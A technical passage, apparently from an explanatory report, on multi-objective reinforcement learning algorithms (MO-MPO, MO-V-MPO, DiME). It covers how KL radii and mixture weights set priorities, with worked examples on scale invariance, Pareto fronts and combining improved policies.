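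| Weights | Left | Up | Right | Best | Left, ×20 | Up, ×20 | Right, ×20 | Best, ×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | up | 12.0 | 31.5 | 40.5 | right |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | right | 18.4 | 54.3 | 72.1 | right |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 | left | 5.6 | 8.7 | 8.9 | right |

With the original rewards, the weights have the effect a designer would expect. After the change of scale, right has the highest weighted sum in every row, even when the second reward has nine times the weight of the first. Up has the highest sum when the first weight is between 0.33 and 0.67 on the original scale, but only when it is between 0.024 and 0.091 on the new one. A designer who knows about the factor of 20 can correct for it, but in a real task the scale that matters is the scale of the returns, which nobody knows before training and which changes as the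 policy improves.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a version of MPO on the weighted sum and found the same shift to right. MPO's temperature did not prevent the shift, because a single temperature rescales the whole sum without changing the balance between the rewards. MO-MPO chose up when the radii were 0.01 for both rewards, right when they were 0.01 and 0.002 to favour the first reward, and left when they were 0.002 and 0.01 to favour the second. It made the same choices before and after the change of scale.

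### Solving for the temperature

The difference comes from step 3. MO-MPO applies MPO's KL-limited reweighting to each objective separately, so each has its own Lagrangian:

L(q, η) = average of E_q[Q_k] − η · (average of KL(q‖π_old) − ε_k).

For a fixed η, the best choice is q = π_old exp(Q_k/η)/Z, where Z(s) is the average of exp(Q_k/η) over actions from π_old and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives log(q/π_old) = Q_k/η − log Z, so the divergence in a state is E_q[Q_k]/η − log Z. Abdolmaleki and colleagues substitute this into L in their 2021 paper. The two terms with E_q[Q_k] cancel, leaving the dual function, which η_k minimises:

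g_k(η) = η · (ε_k + average over states of log Z(s)).

The dual is convex because L is a straight line in η for any given q, and g_k is the upper edge of all these lines. Its slope is

dg_k/dη = ε_k − average of KL(q‖π_old).

Gradient descent therefore raises η_k when the reweighting exceeds its radius and lowers η_k when it falls short. This is the multiplier update of Lagrangian training, applied to the size of a policy change instead of a safety cost. It is much less prone to oscillation because a formula gives the new q as soon as η changes, whereas a policy needs many training steps to adjust to a new λ.

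The first reward in the three-action world has values of 1, 3 and 4. Suppose π_old is uniform and ε_1 = 0.01. For a small radius, the divergence is roughly the variance of the values divided by 2η², so

η ≈ standard deviation / √(2ε) = 1.25 / 0.141 ≈ 8.8.

Minimising the dual exactly gives a temperature η_1 of 8.6. If the first reward is 20 times larger, the approximation gives 176 and exact minimisation gives 172. The values and the temperature both grow by a factor of 20, so Q_1/η_1 stays the same for each action, and q_1 does not change.

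The same holds for any positive factor c. Replacing Q_k by cQ_k turns the dual into c · g_k(η/c), which is minimised at c times the old temperature. Adding a constant to all the values in a state also leaves q_k unchanged, because the constant cancels when the weights are normalised.

### Weights on samples, not a second network

With the default settings, the table of weights q_k has 512 × 20 = 10,240 entries per objective, and the learner discards them after one gradient step. The agent has a single policy network, however many objectives there are. The table only assigns weights to actions sampled from π_old, so if none of the 20 actions in a state is good, q_k can only favour the least bad of them.

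A designer could instead give each objective its own policy network and train it to increase Q_k within the radius ε_k. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe this option for a single objective in their original MPO paper. The resulting method resembles the TRPO and PPO algorithms and needs no separate fitting step, because the improved policy is already a network that can control the agent. With several objectives, the networks would still have to be combined.

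Abdolmaleki and colleagues reject training a network for each q_k in MO-MPO because it would require more computation and would be imprecise. The designer expresses preferences through the radii, so the divergence of each q_k has to equal its radius, but gradient training achieves this only approximately. For small radii, the change in action probabilities grows with the square root of the divergence. A network that stopped at a divergence of 0.0025 instead of 0.01 would therefore give its objective half the intended influence.

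The table isn't exact either, because the learner takes only one gradient step on η_k per batch and estimates the divergence from 20 actions per state. But with a table, the remaining error comes from a single number that is easy to correct. In 2021, Abdolmaleki and colleagues themselves listed the need for exact radii as a disadvantage of MO-MPO. Their later algorithm, Distillation of a Mixture of Experts (DiME), puts the preferences in the mixture weights α_k of the fitting step, so any method of policy improvement can supply the q_k.

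### Fitting one network to all the tables

Step 5 minimises Σ_k KL(q_k‖π_θ). Each divergence consists of a term that doesn't involve π_θ and the term −Σ_a q_k(a|s) log π_θ(a|s). The loss therefore depends on the tables only through their sum. If the network could represent any distribution, and the update limit allowed it, the best fit would be the plain average of the improved policies. In the three-action world, with both radii at 0.01, the first update gives these percentages:

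| Policy | Left | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_old | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| q_1 (first reward) | 27.2 | 34.3 | 38.5 |
| q_2 (second reward) | 38.5 | 34.3 | 27.2 |
| Fitted policy | 32.9 | 34.3 | 32.9 |

Up gains probability in both tables, although it is not the best action for either reward. The gains and losses of left and right nearly cancel. The fitted policy's divergence from π_old is about 0.0002, well within the update limit of 0.001 that Abdolmaleki and colleagues used.

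The next round starts from the fitted policy. Repeating the updates with these rewards, the policy settles at about 95% up, with 2.4% each for left and right. There, q_1 moves 1.5 percentage points from left to right and q_2 moves the same amount from right to left, so their average no longer changes the policy. Training on the equally weighted sum would instead put all the probability on up, because exponentiating the sum multiplies the reweighting factors for the two rewards, and applying the same factors every round eventually leaves only the action with the highest sum.

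For continuous actions, the network usually outputs a bell-shaped distribution, which can't match every average of the improved policies. Suppose π_old has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and value rises linearly with the action for one objective and falls at the same rate for the other. With both radii at 0.1, the two improved policies have means of 0.45 and −0.45. The bell curve that fits them best still has a mean of 0, but its variance grows from 1 to 1.2. An even conflict between the objectives therefore makes the policy explore more widely without favouring either one. This works well when the middle is a reasonable compromise, but badly when the two good actions are to steer left and to steer right around an obstacle, because the mean then points at the obstacle. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted shape of such policies limits how well they can balance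 the objectives.

The update limit δ has its own multiplier, which the learner adjusts in alternation with the network. Gaussian policies have separate limits for the mean and the spread. To check the limit on the mean, the learner combines the network's new mean with the old spread and measures the divergence from π_old. To check the limit on the spread, it combines the old mean with the new spread and measures the divergence again. The limit on the spread is much tighter, to keep the policy from narrowing so early that it stops trying alternatives. In the example of the conflicting objectives, this limit also slows the policy's widening.

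### The on-policy version

MO-MPO is off-policy, so it learns from experience recorded by earlier versions of the policy. Its on-policy counterpart, MO-V-MPO, learns from fresh experience and extends *V-MPO*, a single-objective algorithm by Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019). Each critic estimates the value V(s) of a state instead of the value of each action. The algorithm can't score 20 alternative actions in a state because it only has the outcome of the action the agent took. It computes that action's advantage, which is the return observed over the next several steps, plus the estimated value of the state reached at the end, minus V(s).

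Abdolmaleki and colleagues compute one such advantage A_k for every objective. With a single action per state there is nothing to reweight within a state, so the table covers the state-action pairs of the whole batch:

q_k(s,a) ∝ p_old(s,a) exp(A_k(s,a)/η_k),

where p_old(s,a) is the probability of meeting state s and taking action a under the old policy. The radius ε_k now limits the divergence between these joint distributions, and in the dual the logarithm applies to the average over the whole batch instead of to each state separately. The fitting step is the same as before.

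The algorithm keeps only the half of the batch with the highest advantages. Song and colleagues found that this improves learning substantially, and they note that the temperature and the weights must be computed from the same half. This ranking does not depend on the reward's units, so the method stays invariant to scale.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues used MO-V-MPO to train a simulated humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom to imitate about 40 minutes of recorded human movement. Each of the five objectives measured a different aspect of how closely the humanoid matched the recordings, such as its joint velocities or the position of its centre of mass. The researchers chose MO-V-MPO, the on-policy version, because V-MPO learned this task better than MPO did.

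### What the invariance covers

The proof covers multiplying an objective's values by one positive constant. Other transformations can alter the result, even if they preserve the order of the actions. For example, squaring the first reward in the three-action world turns 1, 3 and 4 into 1, 9 and 16. The share of up in q_1 then falls from 34.3% to 33.3%, so the first reward no longer increases up's share.

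Adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless only if the agent's actions can't change the length of the episode. The Sawyer arm's episodes end early when the force is too high, so a constant bonus would raise the value of actions that keep the episode going, and it would not cancel when the learner normalises the weights.

Each objective also has only one temperature, shared by all states. If action values vary ten times as much in half the states of a batch as in the other half, the divergence in those states is about 100 times larger when the radius is small. They then account for 99% of the objective's total divergence. MO-MPO therefore puts the objectives on a common scale over the batch as a whole, but not within each state.

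The learner also has to fit the temperature. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that DiME is invariant to scale only if the improvement step is, and their method achieves this by adjusting η_k to meet a KL limit. In their 2021 default settings, the temperature starts at 10 and its learning rate is 0.01. With their optimiser, each step changes the temperature by roughly that amount, so it would need about 16,000 steps to reach 172. At a temperature of 10, the enlarged first reward would give right an 88% share in q_1, at a divergence about 70 times the radius. The update limit stops the network from matching q_1 all at once, but until the temperature has risen enough, the first reward has far more influence than the designer intended.

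Critics are sensitive to scale as well. The 2021 critics represent returns on a fixed grid from −150 to 150 and cannot represent values outside that range. To train single agents on many games with very different scores, Song and colleagues had the value network predict normalised returns, with a shift and scale learned for each game. MO-MPO's temperatures do not normalise what a critic learns to predict, because they act only on its output.

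One of the main tests of the invariance is therefore narrower than it looks. Abdolmaleki and colleagues multiplied the humanoid's energy penalty by ten and found that MO-MPO still learned to run well, whereas training on the weighted sum no longer did. But the learner computes that penalty directly from the action, so no critic had to learn the larger values.

Normalising can also magnify errors. If a critic has learned nothing useful yet and its values differ only by random amounts of about 0.001, minimising the dual lowers the temperature to about 0.007 for a radius of 0.01. The resulting q_k moves as far from π_old as it would with an accurate critic, but in a random direction. In a weighted sum, such small errors would hardly matter next to a reward with larger differences. Normalising can also magnify errors for an objective that is irrelevant in most situations, such as wrist force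 while the arm moves freely through the air, if the batch contains few states in which it matters. Abdolmaleki and colleagues warn that large radii tend to destabilise learning early in training, when the critics are still unreliable.

Changing the temperature also cannot fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. The Sawyer arm's wrist sensor registers contact with the hole, but also the gripper's inertia when the arm changes direction quickly. The force penalty therefore discourages abrupt movements in free air as well as hard contact. Multiplying the penalty by a constant changes both effects equally, and MO-MPO cancels the constant. To penalise only contact, a designer would have to redefine the penalty.

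## What does a trust-region radius say about priorities, and how is it chosen?

In MO-MPO, a designer expresses priorities by setting a radius ε_k for each objective k, which limits how much that objective can change the policy in one update. If ε_k = 0, the improved policy for objective k is identical to the current one, so that objective does not affect the direction in which the policy moves.

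A radius doesn't set a level of return or cost, or even ensure that its objective improves. In the earlier three-action world, with a uniform starting policy and radii of 0.01 for the first reward and 0.002 for the second, the first fit gives about 31% left, 34% up and 35% right. The average first reward rises from 2.67 to 2.72, but the average second reward falls from 2.67 to 2.62, even though the second reward's own improved policy would have raised it to 2.75.

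### How much influence a radius gives

Abdolmaleki and colleagues explain that an objective with a larger radius has more influence, but they don't give a formula for how much more. For small radii, a formula follows from their update, but the derivation below is not theirs.

A small radius means a high temperature η_k. The exponent in the reweighting is then small, exp(x) is close to 1 + x, and the improved policy simplifies to

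q_k ≈ π_old · (1 + A_k/η_k),

where the advantage A_k is Q_k minus its average over the current policy's actions in that state. Let σ_k be the spread of Q_k, meaning the typical standard deviation of its values over the actions in a state (the root mean square across the batch). Substituting the small-radius temperature from the three-action example, η_k ≈ σ_k/√(2ε_k), gives

q_k ≈ π_old · (1 + √(2ε_k) · A_k/σ_k).

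The fitting step aims at the plain average of the K improved policies:

π_old · (1 + (√2/K) · Σ_k (√ε_k/σ_k) · A_k).

Each objective's advantage thus enters the update with the weight √ε_k/σ_k.

Two results from other fields support the square root. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of decision-making when probabilities are uncertain, covers the case of a normal distribution and a linear objective. In that case, the most extreme distribution within a KL radius r has a mean exactly √(2r) standard deviations from the original mean, however large r is. *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* (2019) shows, without assuming a normal distribution, that shifting an average by a small amount x takes a divergence of about x²/(2 · variance), which is the same relation solved for the divergence.

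A radius of 0.01 therefore gives about 2.2 times as much influence as a radius of 0.002 (the square root of 5), not 5 times as much. This agrees with an exact calculation for the three-action world, where the second reward's improved policy raises the probability of left above the uniform policy's by 5.2 percentage points at a radius of 0.01 and by 2.3 points at 0.002.

This matters when comparing radii with weights. To express a preference for the first reward, Abdolmaleki and colleagues used either weights of 0.9 and 0.1 or radii of 0.01 and 0.002. The two rewards have the same spread under a uniform policy, so the radii start out equivalent to weights of 0.69 and 0.31. The first weight is then just above 0.67, the point at which right overtakes up in the weighted sum. To match the influence ratio of 9 given by the weights, one radius would have to be 81 times the other.

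### A weighted sum with changing weights

A small update on a weighted sum moves the policy in the direction Σ_k w_k A_k. A small MO-MPO update moves it in the same direction if each w_k is proportional to √ε_k/σ_k. For small steps, MO-MPO therefore resembles training on a weighted sum with weights that the algorithm recomputes at every update. Abdolmaleki and colleagues similarly describe their method as adaptive normalisation that works for any preference, not just equal ones. They also note that a choice of radii doesn't correspond directly to any particular set of weights.

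For the Sawyer arm they set the radii to 0.1 for insertion and 0.05 for wrist force, so insertion has about 1.4 times the influence. Suppose that early in training the insertion values have a spread of 0.5 and the force values a spread of 20. The radii are then equivalent to weights of about 0.98 on insertion and 0.02 on force. If the arm later learns to move gently and the spread of the force values drops to 2, the same radii are equivalent to weights of 0.85 and 0.15. A newton then counts for ten times as much as before, because the differences in force are ten times smaller.

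This keeps the force objective active throughout training, whereas its influence would fade with fixed weights. But it also discards information about how large the gains and losses are. For example, the arm might face the same choice in every state between a fast approach that is better for insertion and a slow one that is better for force. With only two actions, the radius alone determines how far each improved policy moves. Under radii of 0.1 and 0.05, the policy settles at about 88% fast and 12% slow, whether the fast approach adds 0.001 or 1 to the insertion value and whether it adds 1 or 10 newtons of force. With a weighted sum, the policy would depend on those differences.

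The loss is less severe in a real task because all states share one temperature per objective, so an objective still moves the policy more in states where its own values differ more. The normalisation removes only the information about how the stakes compare between objectives. A designer who has that information, for example because each newton of force causes a known amount of wear, has a good reason to use weights instead.

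### Where the approximation fails

With large radii, the improved policies no longer combine like a weighted sum. The table shows where the policy ends up in the three-action world when both rewards have the same radius. The calculation uses the earlier illustrative rewards, starts from a uniform policy and is exact at every step.

| Both radii | Left (%) | Up (%) | Right (%) | Average of each reward |
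|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 0.2 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 95.1 | 2.4 | 2.98 |
| 0.1 | 24.3 | 51.3 | 24.3 | 2.76 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 2.50 |

Up is the second-best action for both rewards. At a small radius, each improved policy shifts probability away from the worst action for its reward, and some of that probability goes to up. At a large radius the temperature is low, so each improved policy concentrates on the best action for its reward, and up loses probability in both. With both radii at 0.5, the agent ends up choosing left or right with equal probability, which is worse for both rewards than always choosing up. An agent maximising an equally weighted sum of the rewards would always choose up. The update limit δ slows the agent's convergence but doesn't change its final policy.

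The approximation also fails when the policy is nearly deterministic. Moving all the probability onto one action requires a divergence of −log π_old(a), which is 0.01 if the action already has a probability of 99% and 0.1 if it has 90.5%. If the divergence required for an objective's best action is smaller than the objective's radius ε_k, the limit stops binding, the temperature falls towards zero and all the weight goes to that action. Raising ε_k further then has no effect.

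Suppose only up and right remain in the three-action world, with radii of 0.01 for the first reward, which favours right, and 0.002 for the second, which favours up. The policy settles at about 99.5% right. At that point, reaching 100% right for the first reward takes a divergence of only 0.005, so raising its radius from 0.01 to 0.1 would leave the policy unchanged. To make the policy choose up more often, the designer has to raise the second radius. At 0.008, for example, the policy settles at about 89% right and 11% up.

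This helps explain an experiment in which Abdolmaleki and colleagues held the first radius at 0.01 and raised the second from 0 to 0.01. The final policies went from always choosing right, through mixtures of right and up, to always choosing up. When they varied the weights of a summed reward instead, the policies quickly put all their probability on one action. They suspect that this makes it harder to explore and find compromises with a weighted sum in more difficult tasks, but the experiment doesn't test that.

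In continuous control, the problem with a nearly deterministic policy is instead that each update can move it only a short distance. The learner samples 20 actions per state, and putting all the weight on one of them takes a divergence of log 20, about 3. A radius of 0.1 is far below that, so the limit keeps binding as long as the actions' values differ. But by the result for normal distributions, a radius of 0.1 lets the mean move by at most about 0.45 standard deviations if values are linear in the action. If the policy becomes ten times narrower, its mean can therefore move only a tenth as far per update. A larger radius would compensate, but only until the update limit on the network stops it from keeping up with the larger steps.

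### The Deep Sea Treasure sweep

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested whether different radii lead to different trade-offs on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard benchmark for learning with several objectives. The agent starts in the top left corner of an 11 × 10 grid with ten treasures and moves one square at a time. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and more distant treasures are worth more. An episode ends when the agent picks up a treasure or after 200 steps. The Pareto front has ten points.

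For the summed reward, they tried 101 pairs of weights, from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0 in steps of 0.01. All the resulting policies were on the front, but they covered only eight of its ten points. For MO-MPO, they tried 303 settings, with a time radius of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05 and a treasure radius between 0.5 and 1.5 times that, varying the multiple in steps of 0.01. All of these policies were on the front too, and they covered all ten points.

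This is weak evidence that varying the radii reaches more trade-offs than varying the weights, because MO-MPO had three times as many attempts. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also point out that training on the summed reward found the best policy for its weights in all but three cases, so they expect a better choice of weights to reach all ten points. The two missing treasures are probably optimal only for narrow ranges of weights, which an evenly spaced grid can skip.

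The sweep is more useful for choosing radii. At all three time radii, similar ratios of the treasure radius to the time radius produced similar policies, and higher ratios led the agent to more valuable treasures. The useful ratios were also close to 1. By the square-root rule, varying the relative influence of the treasure objective only between about 0.7 and 1.2 covered the whole front. A designer who started with equal radii and adjusted from there would therefore have found every trade-off without knowing what the treasures were worth.

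### Choosing the radii in practice

Abdolmaleki and colleagues generally choose radii between 0.001 and 0.1. By the square-root rule, the two ends of this range differ in influence by a factor of 10. Their advice starts with the ranking of the objectives:

- If all objectives matter equally, give them the same radius.
- If a task comes with penalties for energy, force or impacts, give the task the larger radius. Otherwise the agent may learn to do nothing, since standing still usually avoids the penalty.
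- If learning is unstable early on, the radii may be too large. If it is slow, they may be too small.

They add that multiplying all radii by the same moderate factor usually leads to much the same policy. The Deep Sea Treasure results support this for a factor of five, but it isn't a general rule. In the three-action world, raising the radii from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the probability of up from 95% to 51%. Up is the most likely action at both settings, so the change affects an agent that samples its actions but not one that always takes the most likely action.

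The settings for their larger experiments show how this helps a designer. For the running humanoid, they fixed the task radius at 0.1 and tried penalty radii up to 0.15. For a simulated robot hand that had to press a block or turn a dial without hard impacts, they fixed it at 0.01 and tried penalty radii up to 0.015. In both cases the largest penalty radius was 1.5 times the task radius. For the summed reward, they tried penalty weights up to 0.15 on the humanoid but up to 0.9 on the hand, because useful weights depend on the scale of the rewards.

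A preference still doesn't determine an exact radius. On the humanoid, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 100 penalty radii, and they list the amount of computation such searches need as a limitation of their method. Under the square-root rule, doubling an objective's influence takes a radius four times as large, so spacing trial values by a constant factor rather than by equal steps can make the search more efficient.

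### Setting priorities in the fitting step

DiME, the later algorithm by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, expresses priorities through mixture weights instead of radii. It fits the network by minimising

average over states of Σ_k α_k KL(q_k‖π_θ).

The mixture weight α_k determines how heavily the network is penalised for failing to match objective k's improved policy. The ideal fit is a weighted average of the improved policies, in which objective k's share is α_k divided by the sum of all mixture weights. MO-MPO's fitting step is the special case in which all mixture weights are equal, so the ideal fit is a plain average.

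The radii no longer need to differ. In their experiments with several rewards, Abdolmaleki and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 for every objective. They set the task's mixture weight to 1 and varied the penalty's from 0.3 to 1.5. For small radii, the derivation above gives each objective a weight of α_k√ε_k/σ_k, so with a common radius, an objective's influence is proportional to its mixture weight α_k.

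Since any method can supply the improved policies, DiME can even use one that needs no computing at all. One of the applications that Abdolmaleki and colleagues consider is learning from a fixed dataset while staying close to the behaviour recorded in it. They score each action for closeness by log(π_b/π_old), where π_b is the recorded policy. At a temperature of 1, the reweighting gives

π_old · exp(log(π_b/π_old)) = π_b,

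so the improved policy for this objective is simply the recorded one. Fitting to it is ordinary imitation of the dataset, and the agent needs only the recorded actions, not their probabilities.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues consider mixture weights easier to interpret than radii, because they weight policies rather than limit a divergence. This is true of a single update, but a mixture weight is not the objective's share of the final behaviour. In the earlier choice between a fast and a slow approach, if insertion has five times the mixture weight of force and both radii are 0.1, insertion accounts for 83% of the mixture. But the policy ends up choosing the fast approach about 98% of the time, because the small imbalance recurs at every update.

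Abdolmaleki and colleagues multiplied the humanoid's energy penalty by ten to test whether DiME's results depend on reward scales. Policies trained with DiME performed about as well as before at each of two mixture-weight settings. When training used a weighted sum of the rewards instead, a penalty weight of 0.05 had given better results than 0.01 on the original scale, but policies trained with 0.05 earned no task reward after the change.

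They also made the mixture weights an input to the policy and the critics, so that the designer doesn't have to commit to one preference before training. They drew new weights at random for each episode. After training, the designer can try different preferences on a single policy instead of training one for each.

Limiting the final cost requires a threshold, which neither radii nor mixture weights provide. A threshold can also apply to the return. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), which also builds on MPO, minimises the cost while keeping the return above a given level. Abdolmaleki and colleagues object that the designer must then know in advance what return the agent can reach.

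| Setting | Unit | What it fixes | What the designer must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (w_k) | reward per unit of objective k | the exchange rate between objectives throughout training | how large the returns will be, or what a unit of each objective is worth |
| Lagrange multiplier (λ_k) | reward per unit of cost k | the current exchange rate, which training adjusts until the cost meets its threshold | the threshold, and a suitable step size for the adjustments |
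| KL radius (ε_k) | none | how far objective k's improved policy may move in one update | which objectives matter more and roughly by how much, but not their scales |
| Mixture weight (α_k) | none | the share of objective k's improved policy in the fitting step | the same as for the radius |
| Constraint threshold (d_k) | the unit of cost k, added up over an episode with discounting | the largest expected cost k of the finished policy | which cost is acceptable, and whether a useful policy can stay below it |

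## Which trade-offs can each approach reach?

A small MO-MPO update moves the policy in the same direction as a small update on a suitably weighted sum of the objectives. Over a whole training run, the two approaches can end at different policies, because training on a sum multiplies together the action preferences for each objective, while MO-MPO averages them by fitting one network to several improved policies.

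### One likelihood, two bounds

In their 2021 paper, Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive both approaches from one likelihood. For each objective k they define an event R_k, meaning that the policy has improved on that objective, and they model its probability after action a in state s as proportional to exp(Q_k(s,a)/η_k). Averaging this over the actions of a policy π gives p_π(R_k|s), the probability of improvement under π. With mixture weights α_k that add up to 1, the aim is to maximise

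F(π) = Σ_k α_k · average over states of log p_π(R_k|s).

As in MPO, any auxiliary distribution q gives a lower bound on each term. Apart from a constant,

log p_π(R_k|s) ≥ E_q[Q_k(s,a)]/η_k − KL(q‖π).

The two approaches part here. If all the bounds share a single q, the best choice at the current policy is

q ∝ π_old exp(Σ_k α_k Q_k/η_k),

and with one temperature for all objectives this is the MPO update on a weighted sum. If each bound has its own q_k, the problem splits into one problem per objective, and the solutions are the familiar improved policies q_k ∝ π_old exp(Q_k/η_k).

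Raising each q_k to the power α_k, multiplying the results and normalising the product gives the shared q again. A weighted sum therefore produces a weighted geometric mean of the improved policies, while DiME's ideal fit is their arithmetic mean, Σ_k α_k q_k. Statisticians have long studied both ways of combining distributions. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) calls the arithmetic version a mixture or linear pool, and the geometric version a product of experts or logarithmic pool.

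Which of the two a fitting step produces depends on the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) restates the classical identities:

Σ_k α_k KL(q_k‖π) = KL(arithmetic mean‖π) + constant,

Σ_k α_k KL(π‖q_k) = KL(π‖geometric mean) + constant.

DiME and MO-MPO fit the final policy by minimising a KL divergence with the improved policies as the first argument, so the result is an average of those policies. Reversing the arguments would multiply the improved policies instead, each still with its own temperature. This would amount to using a weighted sum of rescaled values, which keeps the invariance to reward scales but loses the averaging.

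### Why averaging gives no objective a veto

Suppose the current policy chooses between an unsafe and a safe action with equal probability. The improved policy for the task puts 0.8 on the unsafe action, and the improved policy for safety puts 0.01 on it. With equal weights, the two ways of combining them give:

| Policy | Unsafe action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.500 | 0.500 |
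| Improved for the task | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Improved for safety | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.405 | 0.595 |
| Geometric mean, normalised | 0.167 | 0.833 |

For the last row, √(0.8 × 0.01) is 0.089 and √(0.2 × 0.99) is 0.445, and dividing each by their total gives the probabilities.

Averaging the two policies with equal weights leaves the unsafe action with a probability of at least 0.40, half of the task policy's 0.8, even if the safety policy gives it zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists this as a general disadvantage of averaging, since no member of a group can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability. In a product, a zero from any member with a positive weight removes the outcome. Raising the safety radius would hardly help in the example, because the safety policy already gives the unsafe action almost no probability.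 To bring the unsafe action down to 0.05 in this update, the designer would have to give the safety policy about 95% of the mixture weight.

The geometric mean isn't always safer, though. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes it as an average of log-odds, so very low and very high probabilities carry equally large weight in it. If the task policy put 0.9999 on the unsafe action, the geometric mean would leave 0.91 on it and the arithmetic mean only 0.505. With finite action values and a temperature above zero, no improved policy puts exactly zero on an action, so when the policies are multiplied, safety strongly influences the result only if its preference is strong compared with the task's.

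Repeated updates can change how often the averaged policy chooses the unsafe action. The two improved policies in the table correspond to radii of about 0.19 for the task and 0.64 for safety. If training continues with those radii, the averaged policy chooses the unsafe action 36% of the time after the second update and settles at about 30%. With both radii a tenth as large, it settles at about 5%. By then the safety radius no longer binds, and the task radius alone determines the rate, which is about 2.6 times ε_task for small radii. Reaching 1% therefore requires a task radius of about 0.004. Training on a weighted sum would instead remove one of the two actions completely, and which one depends on the weights and the sizes of the values.

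The example also shows that F, the likelihood both approaches are nominally meant to raise, does not measure safety. With both temperatures fixed at their first-round values, averaging settles on a policy that takes the unsafe action 34% of the time, which is where F is highest. Multiplying removes the unsafe action but leaves F lower than it was under the even policy. F can fall because a single q cannot match several different improved policies at once. This leaves a gap between the bound and F, so raising the bound doesn't necessarily raise F. Separate q_k close the gap, so each exact round of fitting raises F or leaves it unchanged.

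### Two peaks and one bell curve

The fitted policy in that example could take any shape. In continuous control it is usually a Gaussian, which has only one peak. Suppose the improved policies for two objectives are Gaussians centred on steering commands of −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of the two densities has two peaks, and only 0.1% of its probability lies within 0.5 of zero.

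The Gaussian that best fits this average has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.1. It puts 19% of its probability within 0.5 of zero, and its density at zero is 1.6 times its density at either of the average's two peaks. Its most likely command is therefore 0, which both improved policies make unlikely. Abdolmaleki and colleagues evaluate their trained policies by executing the mean action instead of sampling, and an agent tested this way would choose 0 every time. Multiplying the two bell curves does not solve the problem, because their product also peaks at 0 and is narrower.

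Improved policies are rarely this far apart in practice. Producing them again from the fitted Gaussian would take radii of about 1.4, whereas the usual radii are at most 0.1. But when the objectives conflict evenly, the mean stays in the middle at small radii too, as in the earlier case of steering around an obstacle. This can let the agent reach trade-offs that a weighted sum misses.

### Trade-offs that no weight selects

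In the illustration of Lagrangian training, policy A had a task return of 10 and a cost of 8, and policy B had a return of 6 and a cost of 2. If the third policy, C, has a cost of 5 and a return of 7 instead of the earlier 9, it is still on the Pareto front of the three, because it has a lower cost than A and a higher return than B.

At multiplier λ, C scores 7 − 5λ. It beats A, which scores 10 − 8λ, only if λ is above 1, and it beats B, which scores 6 − 2λ, only if λ is below 1/3. No multiplier satisfies both conditions. At λ = 2/3, A and B tie at 4.67, and C is one point behind. On a graph of return against cost, C lies below the straight line from B to A. A front that dips below a line like this is called concave.

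Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared DiME with weighted sums on two standard test problems, one with a convex front and one with a concave front. In each, the agent picks a single number a and incurs two costs:

- Schaffer: a² and (a − 2)²
- Fonseca–Fleming: 1 − exp(−(a − 1)²) and 1 − exp(−(a + 1)²)

The Schaffer front is convex. With weight w on the first cost and 1 − w on the second, the best action is a = 2(1 − w), so varying the weight covers the whole front. The Fonseca–Fleming front, which runs from a = −1 to a = 1, is concave, and weighted sums found only its extremes, whatever the weights. DiME found solutions along the entire front in both problems.

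The weights fail on the second problem because no choice of weights makes the actions between about −0.96 and 0.96 optimal. At a = 0, both costs are 0.63. With equal weights, the best actions are about 0.96 and −0.96, where one cost is almost zero and the other is 0.98, so the average is 0.49 instead of 0.63. Changing the weights only moves the best action between 0.96 and 1 or between −1 and −0.96, so a finer grid of weights would not find the actions in between. In Deep Sea Treasure, by contrast, Abdolmaleki and colleagues expected a better choice of weights to find the two missing treasures.

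Concave fronts may also occur in larger tasks. When a simulated humanoid had to walk while saving energy, training on the weighted sum produced policies that walked but used a lot of energy and policies that used no energy and earned no reward, with nothing in between. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suspect a concave front, but nobody knows the true front. Training may instead have got stuck on policies that stand still.

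### If the agent may choose at random

The usual reply to such examples is that a mixture of A and B does better than C. Choosing A or B with equal probability before each episode gives an expected return of 8 at an expected cost of 5, while C returns 7 at the same cost. In the Fonseca–Fleming problem, the weighted sum found the extremes a = 1 and a = −1, and choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected cost of 0.49 on each objective. The cost is 0.63 on each at a = 0, in the middle of the front that DiME found.

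This result is general and rests on the same convexity as the zero duality gap. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) that if policies may be random, the achievable returns form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. A policy is then Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the returns with positive weights. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a matching result for long-run average costs. The corners of the polytope correspond to deterministic policies, and a mixture of at most K Pareto-optimal deterministic policies, where K is the number of objectives, is optimal for any scoring rule under which a lower cost is always better.

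Using a separate improved policy for each objective doesn't select C either, if the agent can represent any mixture. For example, if A, B and C are three actions in a single decision and training starts from a uniform policy with both radii at 0.01, the first averaged update lowers the probability of C from 33.3% to 32.1%. That probability keeps falling towards zero, and the policy ends up at the same coin flip between A and B.

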